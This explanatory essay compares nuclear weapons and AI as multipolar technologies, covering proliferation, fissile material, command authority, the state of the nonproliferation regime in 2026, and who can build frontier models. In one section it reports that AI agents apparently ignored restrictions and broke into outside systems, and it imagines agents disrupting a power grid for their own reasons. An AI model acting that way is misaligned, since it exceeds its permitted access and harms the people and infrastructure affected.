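# Nuclear weapons and AI compared: how each spreads, who commands it, and whether the fear of unstable leaders applies to both

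## What is being compared when nuclear weapons and AI are called multipolar?

Nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both called multipolar because several independent actors hold them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. A less settled group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, builds the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Scholars, officials and AI executives often reason from nuclear weapons to AI because both could do harm on a very large scale and the world has eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons.

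A common part of this reasoning is that humanity has survived several nuclear powers, some of them badly led, so perhaps it can survive several holders of powerful AI. The world has had more than one nuclear power since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some of those powers have had erratic leaders. Richard Nixon grew angry and paranoid as his presidency fell apart, according to *The President's Weapon* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, and he alone controlled the American arsenal until the moment he resigned.

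Other people find the same record more worrying. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about what might happen if engineers build AI that follows orders, describes the nuclear standoff as "fairly similar" to a world of many such AIs. But only nine countries have had to maintain that standoff, and the post's author expects the number of AI holders to keep rising until somebody attacks first. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for spreading AI among many actors, instead warns that rivals with civilisation-destroying weapons might strike early if they thought one AI project was about to take over the world.

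The reassuring argument conflates three claims. The first is about how many actors can build or obtain the technology. The second is about whether each additional holder makes disaster more likely or the holders restrain one another. The third is about whether one reckless or disturbed person in charge is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The long nuclear peace is weak evidence about anything else until we know which of these explains it. If it lasted because the bomb is so hard to make that few states ever got one, it offers little reassurance about a technology that thousands of groups could obtain. If deterrence kept the peace, we need to find out whether an AI attack would be as easy to trace and would bring retaliation as damaging. If it lasted because no leader, however erratic, ever gave the order, we should look at the people and procedures between a leader and a weapon, and ask whether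 an AI company has anything like them. The peace may also have been luck, which we can't rule out from a single planet's history.

### The terms

A technology is multipolar when several independent actors hold it and none of them can control the others. Nuclear weapons are multipolar, since the United States cannot order Russia to disarm. The opposite is unipolar. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the extreme form as a single superintelligent system (one vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) under one global authority that keeps every rival in check. Theorists long assumed that AI would reach this extreme. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a lasting multipolar balance is more probable, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and partly because the leading competitors are close together.

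Proliferation is the spread of a technology to actors that did not have it before. The classic case is the Soviet Union, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949. With AI, the word also covers spread to actors other than states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the proliferation of AI hackers and AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

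Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. These materials are scarce and hard to produce, and *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them.

The usual AI counterpart is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processors. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider this the closest parallel between the two technologies, since each needs a finite physical input that few actors possess. By their figures, the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

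Training an AI model produces its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model, whether the copy was stolen or, as with Meta's Llama models, published by the developer. A nuclear weapon can't be copied this way, because someone who steals the blueprints still has to get plutonium and build the bomb.

Command authority is the recognised power to order that a weapon or system be used. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that when President Harry Truman learned in August 1945 that the American military was preparing to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan, he told commanders not to use another without his explicit approval. The president alone still holds this power in the United States, an arrangement that *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists) traces to a 1948 National Security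 Council decision. Nobody has written down an equivalent rule for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) draws a partial parallel with the heads of frontier AI companies, who decide when to release a model.

### Two kinds of unstable decision-maker

An "unstable leader" with nuclear weapons is a human being. With AI, the phrase can mean either a person who controls an AI system or the system itself, and writers switch between the two meanings without saying so.

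The fear of unstable leaders, when applied to AI, can concern an unstable human who controls an obedient AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes this fear. The post supposes that alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, succeeds at least to the point where AIs follow instructions. Disaster comes anyway, because a vicious person orders an attack while better people hope for peace. Nuclear history is directly relevant here because many leaders have controlled nuclear weapons, some of them while drunk, ill or enraged.

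It can also mean that the system itself behaves erratically or pursues aims nobody gave it. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026), a former adviser to President Barack Obama, asks readers to imagine AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) deciding to disrupt a power grid for reasons only they understand. Rhodes wrote this after reports that OpenAI's agents had ignored restrictions and broken into outside systems. A warhead can go off by accident, but it has no aims, so past leaders' behaviour is poor evidence about this danger.

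The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. A perfectly obedient AI will not turn on its owner, but it will also carry out an insane order that a human officer might refuse. An AI that refuses some orders offers protection against a bad owner, but because it then makes decisions of its own, somebody has to decide how far to trust its judgement.

### Where the analogy came from and who uses it

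Scholars were drawing lessons for AI from the atomic bomb by 2015, when Katja Grace published a study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to prevent nuclear catastrophe before any bomb existed. The comparison became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, as Klyman and Piliero recount, leading AI scientists had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also recommended an international institution like the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether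 he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

The US government has mostly drawn a different comparison, with the race to build the bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic weapons. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A year later Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in Gruber (2026), used the nuclear analogy to argue about who should command AI. He asked readers to imagine a private company that had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military. He argued that the government would have every incentive to destroy such a company.

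People who fear both technologies also compare them. At the Vatican in July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt what *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) describes as dual arms races. In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of "AI governance" (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He doubted that anyone could lump together what is happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it, and he preferred to seek minimum guarantees from the leading companies.

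### What scholars have done with it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of academic work on the comparison. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She found 43 works and sorted them by the problem each addresses.

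Some comparisons draw on the years around 1945, when people knew that a transformative technology was coming or had just arrived. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that no AI developer should put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. Others look at the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control. On one reading, Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage could be rejected for the same reason.

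A second body of work concerns rivalry between states. Its scholars borrow ideas such as deterrence and the arms race, though most deny that AI competition as a whole is an arms race. One model that Hatz describes combines the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race. In this model, spending more on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

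The works on international institutions often discuss the IAEA, and most of them stress its limits as a model. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has brought governments to a common view of the danger. The remaining works, which are the most hopeful, deal with safety regulation within one country and often use the nuclear power station rather than the bomb as their precedent. The questions they cover include whether AI developers should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and whether the liability law for reactor accidents could apply to AI disasters.

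Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that most writers who make it are not looking for a policy to copy. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, which can help an analyst say exactly how the AI case differs. They also learn what to avoid from nuclear failures, and it is useful to know when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Bold schemes for AI are also easier to discuss because people in the 1940s seriously proposed schemes as bold as having nations hand over atomic energy to an international body.

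This is a good defence of the literature, but Hatz's sample leans towards people who already thought the comparison was worth pursuing, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory.

It is a much weaker defence of the argument that because the world survived several nuclear powers, it can survive several holders of AI. That argument uses the outcome in one field as evidence about the outcome in another, so it is only as good as the likeness between the two. It also faces a problem that Hatz's authors acknowledge: there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can tell how often such an age would end well. Command authority is not among Hatz's four problem areas, and Gibbons, writing a year later, lists command and control among the parts of the analogy that analysts have neglected.

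### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

A nuclear weapon serves only to destroy or deter, while AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Klyman and Piliero give the standard example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two activities. There is no comparable boundary between peaceful and harmful AI models.

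This changes each part of the survival argument, starting with acquisition. Few governments have ever had a reason to want a nuclear weapon, while almost any business has a reason to want a capable AI model. Private firms therefore build most models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by private firms in 2023 and two by governments. Horowitz and Kahn add that a first bomb transforms a state's position immediately, whereas the value of AI grows gradually, so it is harder to say when an actor counts as an AI power.

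*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war because its damage spreads through connected systems in uncertain ways. Deterrence depends on the victim being able to recognise an attack and respond to it, so it works less well against harm that builds up from disinformation and mistrust.

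The decisions also differ. A nuclear launch is a single order from one recognisable person, for one purpose. A company head who releases a model gives it to a great many strangers, and, as Gibbons notes, the harm comes later, when some of them misuse it. "Holder" is also harder to define for AI. A holder of nuclear weapons is a state with warheads, while a holder of AI could be the company that trained a model, anyone with a copy of the weights, or a customer with an account. The number of AI holders ranges from a handful to millions, depending on which of these one counts.

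## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel secretly built a weapon in 1967 and has never acknowledged it. India tested what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosive" in 1974, Pakistan tested a weapon in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. No other state has acquired them since.

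Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa is the only one that built its own weapons and then gave them up. It decided to do so in 1989, when it had six. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and traded them for economic and security assistance. Others stopped before they had a bomb. Sweden began working on one in the 1940s and stopped in the 1960s. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s and abandoned it under American pressure. Libya renounced its programme in December 2003.

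In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought an American president might have to deal with as many as 25 before the end of the 1970s. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and warning of what might happen if the talks failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban that summer, so it is a little unfair to treat his warning as a failed prediction.

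The study behind it named countries. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had secretly told Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa acquired it later, and the other four never did. The two most recent nuclear states, Pakistan and North Korea, were not on the list.

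Most experts of the period wrongly expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make a bomb once it was physically able to. If that rule had held, there would now be dozens of nuclear states. Either the ability was harder to get than people thought, or countries that had it learned to resist the temptation.

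### Knowledge spread early

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American government laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing how hard it was to design a nuclear bomb. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design one. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because analysts who had once asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb had begun to worry about an indefinite number of others.

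According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" even if it built only a few. They could read any open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but they had to avoid secret information. Their supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised.

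The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory expected, and about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Selden then gave secret briefings around Washington. They learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that the weapon would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The historian Alex Wellerstein recalled in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that the report attracted great attention when the public heard about it in 2003, because an official study from the 1960s had found that essentially no design secrets were left.

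James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The design was also only on paper, and building a weapon takes practical skills that people mostly learn by working beside someone who already has them. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to believe that secrecy about design is what kept the number of nuclear states down.

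A better explanation may be that producing fissile material required an industry, even though three young physicists could supply the design. The same report identified this production as the main expense. It estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million in the prices of the day, and that running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year.

### Fissile material did not

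Uranium ore is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest, so enrichment plants have to separate it using the tiny difference in mass. Most modern plants do this with centrifuges that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them running in sequence for long periods.

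Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor creates it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. The used fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. A country that wants to make weapons from plutonium needs both the reactor and the plant.

Either way, the project takes years, requires a lot of money and engineering talent, and is difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph the construction, and instruments can detect heat or traces of material from the plants. Many components are so specialised that an unusual order may alert an intelligence agency. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that final assembly of a weapon, by contrast, can take place unnoticed in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the nuclear material.

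The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got round part of this barrier. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's uranium programme. His network later sold designs and components to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen and workshops in several countries to get past export controls. Its customers could skip years of research and avoid placing suspicious orders themselves.

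Khan had made it possible for a government to buy an enrichment plant in pieces, which was alarming. But the buyer could not copy a plant and still had to build and run one. Libya spent years buying equipment but had not produced enriched uranium on any useful scale by October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

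### Why capable states held back

Robichaud thinks there are only nine nuclear states mainly because almost every other country weighed the benefits and drawbacks of having the bomb and decided against it. About two dozen countries without the bomb keep some of the capacity to make one.

Alliances reduced the need for states to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up their nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. West Germany, for example, could rely on American weapons for protection without paying for its own or frightening its neighbours.

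Trying to build nuclear weapons also became harder and riskier. After India's test in 1974, exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common rules about what they would sell and on what conditions. A government that ignored the rules risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

Robichaud also points to norms, and gives them perhaps the greatest weight. As people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons, and the weapons lost some of their appeal as a mark of national standing. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty that makes their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Such zones let neighbours reassure one another that none of them is about to start an arms race.

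The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

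The IAEA checks whether members keep the promise. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the sites that handle it. Inspectors visit the sites, audit operating records, seal containers and install cameras so that they would notice if material went missing. The agency aims for about a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion large enough to matter.

Inspectors can miss a secret plant because a cheating state will not declare it. Iraq was a treaty member in good standing until a large covert weapons programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but it binds only the states that accept it, about 140 so far. The treaty also allows members to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for civilian use. A patient government can therefore get very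 close to a bomb without breaking any rule, and Robichaud suspects that Iran might already have one if it had not started weapons work too early.

### Which explanation does more

Healey's rule fails most clearly in the rich countries. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to carry out the whole process of making nuclear fuel and have not built weapons. Japan and Germany, both rich industrial countries, are not held back by a shortage of centrifuges. North Korea and Pakistan are far poorer, yet they built weapons. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who launched Pakistan's programme, had said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary. The difficulty of making fissile material is therefore a serious obstacle, but a sufficiently determined state can overcome it.

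Not every country that stopped pursuing the bomb chose freely, though. South Korea's government wanted one because it doubted that American troops would stay, and it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States found out and made clear that the alliance was at stake, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. In one sense South Korea weighed the consequences and decided against the bomb, but the United States had determined what those consequences would be. It had time to do so because a reprocessing plant is a large, conspicuous purchase that takes a long time to complete.

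The two explanations therefore depend on each other more than the usual debate suggests. Sanctions, threats and offers of protection take time to work, and fissile material is slow enough to produce that governments have that time. Inspectors can check whether states are keeping their promises because the material can come from relatively few places. If any competent government could make a bomb in a basement within a month, Japan and South Korea would have little reason to trust each other's treaty commitments, and both might well decide that going without nuclear weapons was foolish.

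Obtaining fissile material is almost the only barrier for terrorist groups, since they have no alliance to lose and few assets to sanction. After the September 2001 attacks, Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, thought a technically skilled and well-resourced group could build a weapon if it had the material. As far as anyone knows, no group has obtained it.

Political choice, some of it coerced, may explain most of the gap between the nine nuclear states and the thirty or so that could probably build the weapons. The difficulty of producing fissile material may explain why there are only about thirty candidates, rather than every state and many private groups. It also gave political efforts a chance to work, because the plants that produce the material are slow to build and visible. Anyone who hopes to limit AI through similar political efforts needs to ask what would take the place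 of those plants.

### The position in 2026

The number of nuclear states has not changed for twenty years, but the politics that kept it low are under strain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, including more than 2,000 on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other state, while North Korea may have assembled about 60.

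The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. *World nuclear forces*, the SIPRI Yearbook chapter these figures come from, estimates that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Such estimates are also becoming harder to make. The United States and Russia had exchanged official data on their deployments under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, but it expired in February without a replacement. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

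In May 2026, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at the New York conference that reviews the treaty about every five years. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, reports in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that a central obstacle was a sentence saying Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

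That may overstate the damage, because the treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document. The earlier failures also came from particular quarrels, over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015 and over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant in 2022. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. But SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees a deeper problem, which is that other states agreed to do without the bomb on the understanding that the nuclear powers would move towards disarmament, and those powers are visibly moving the other way.

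Iran is the most urgent case. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the time, a short technical step from weapons grade. Nobody outside Iran can now say where that uranium is. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed facilities in November 2026, and that their only visits in the previous quarter were to an undamaged power station. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan one day before the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether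 it contains nuclear material.

A new war broke out in February 2026, and the deal meant to end it would also cover Iran's uranium. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes the terms of a June memorandum between Washington and Tehran, which would at least make the uranium less useful for a bomb. Iran has since repeated that it will not send its uranium abroad, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) indicates that by December the American president was publicly doubtful about the negotiations.

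The episode supports the bottleneck argument up to a point. The attackers targeted the enrichment plants because those were the part of the programme that was hard to replace and easy to find. Attackers lose most of that advantage once a state has made the material, because a few hundred kilograms of uranium will fit in a few vehicles. The bombing also ended the inspections that had kept track of the stockpile. Other governments may have concluded from the attack that they would be safer with nuclear weapons. SIPRI's director notes that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend the weapons as a guarantee against attack.

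Some countries that rely on American protection are debating whether it is enough. Several European governments, including Germany's, have shown interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France was discussing this with Germany and Britain, and ordered an increase in the French arsenal. The European debate has so far been mainly about being protected by another ally's weapons. South Koreans talk more openly about building their own. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, and polls have found majorities in favour for years.

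If Robichaud is right that alliances did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, these are the countries to watch. They have the engineers and the money to build them, but held back because they trusted the US promise to defend them. If South Korea decided to build nuclear weapons, that would show how much of the restraint of the last fifty years depended on that promise.

### How AI could help both sides

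The difficulty of hiding a nuclear programme can also change. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies for concealing nuclear work and technologies for detecting it, and they expect AI to speed up the development of both.

A capable language model could help a state conceal a weapons programme by standing in for some of the specialists it needs, including the practical know-how that people normally learn on the job. By itself this matters less than it sounds, because the Nth Country Experiment suggests that design expertise was not the scarcest input even in the 1960s, and Allison and Herzog accept that the supply of material sets limits that advice cannot remove. They worry more about AI that helps a state run its enrichment or reprocessing, or that works alongside 3D printing to make components that export controls would otherwise stop. Both uses would directly affect the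 supply of material. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who is more sceptical and thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before.

People looking for secret nuclear programmes can also use AI to search satellite images for new construction, check trade and shipping records for suspicious purchases, and monitor cameras at inspected sites. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. But detection could fall behind, because companies improve general-purpose AI continuously for paying customers, while governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after failures, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and the exposure of Khan's network.

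Allison and Herzog turn this into a simple model. *P*(*t*) is a score for how well a state can hide a programme at time *t*, and *D*(*t*) is a score for how well the outside world can detect one. The difference between them, *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which reflects a judgement that detectors are now comfortably ahead. Concealment then climbs along a smooth curve towards a ceiling of 120, and detection rises in steps. The model assumes ten capable states, each with a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret weapons programme, or one attempt somewhere every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is

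*R* = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(*t*) [1 − Pr(detection at *t*)] d*t*,

where λ is the yearly rate of attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*R*). The table gives that chance for three speeds of progress in concealment. The "crash programme" is a set of large, early investments in detection. In the last two columns, states also become more willing to try once concealment is far ahead.

| Concealment capability doubles about every | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, bolder states | Crash programme, bolder states |
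|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection looks like an excellent investment if AI progresses slowly and a poor one if it progresses fast. But Allison and Herzog say these results are illustrations, and the pattern depends heavily on the numbers they chose. The crash programme raises the detection score to 82, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment must eventually overtake detection, and the speed of AI affects only when. Even in the slowest case, the model's formulas put that point about four months after the ten years end. If concealment's ceiling were below 82, the crash programme would keep detection ahead permanently. Nobody knows the real ceiling, which depends largely on how far anyone can shrink or disguise an enrichment plant.

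In the bottom row, where AI advances quickly, the chance of an undetected programme rises from 33 to 76 per cent when states respond to the opportunity. This increase reflects political choices more than the quality of sensors. Allison and Herzog therefore suggest that in such a world governments would gain more from controlling the spread of AI models, and from giving nervous states security assurances so that fewer of them want a bomb, than from buying better detectors.

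## How many actors can build or obtain a frontier AI model?

About five companies, all American, can train a frontier AI model. Roughly ten others, mostly Chinese, can train a model that is some months behind the best. Because several of these trailing companies publish their models' weights, tens of thousands of organisations could probably run such a model on chips they own or rent. More than a billion people can use a capable model through a company's app or website. People who disagree about whether AI is spreading or remains concentrated among a few actors are often counting different groups.

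### The companies that can train one

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that American developers have made every model at the top of the index since 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. For scale, eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 from its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

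Judged by scores alone, only two or three companies lead in any given month. Compute gives a steadier count, since a company whose scores fall behind can recover if it has enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five frontier developers in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under a million, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. These are median estimates with wide ranges, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

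Including all five is a matter of judgement. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, behind the other American leaders but ahead of every Chinese model at the time. SpaceX has very many chips but now rents some to Anthropic and Google.

Staying in this group is extremely expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. About half of its compute in 2025 went on serving customers. Computing and the facilities behind it cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These budgets are a better guide to the price of entry than the cost of any one training run, because most of the research compute at these companies goes on experiments to find out what will work rather than on the final run that produces a model.

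More companies could build frontier models if they wanted to. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, several times what the five developers had been using a few months before.

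Amazon and Microsoft are a little like Japan, which could build nuclear weapons but has not. They have the hardware and good engineers, but so far they have mostly chosen to supply other companies' models instead of competing at the frontier with their own. The comparison is loose because Microsoft would not face sanctions if it decided to compete.

No government is in the group. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support, and sales to these projects made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of the projects, according to Epoch AI, so the state is usually a sponsor or a customer.

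### The companies some months behind

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Chinese developers that appear most often in discussions of the race are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), with Baidu further behind. Developers outside China include Mistral in France and newer American firms such as Thinking Machines. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists Thinking Machines' open-weight model, Inkling, among the releases of July 2026. That makes nine developers, and "roughly ten" allows for one or two that outsiders have overlooked. The count is inexact because it depends on how many months behind a developer can be and still be included.

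Nearly matching a leading model a few months later takes much less computation than training the leading model. In data published by Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, and GPT-5, released five months earlier, scores 150. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. The estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many, although Epoch AI labels that figure speculative.

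The followers also have far less to spend. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho thinks such companies can probably stay fairly close but can't make up a tenfold disadvantage without a big algorithmic breakthrough.

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising, and was 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

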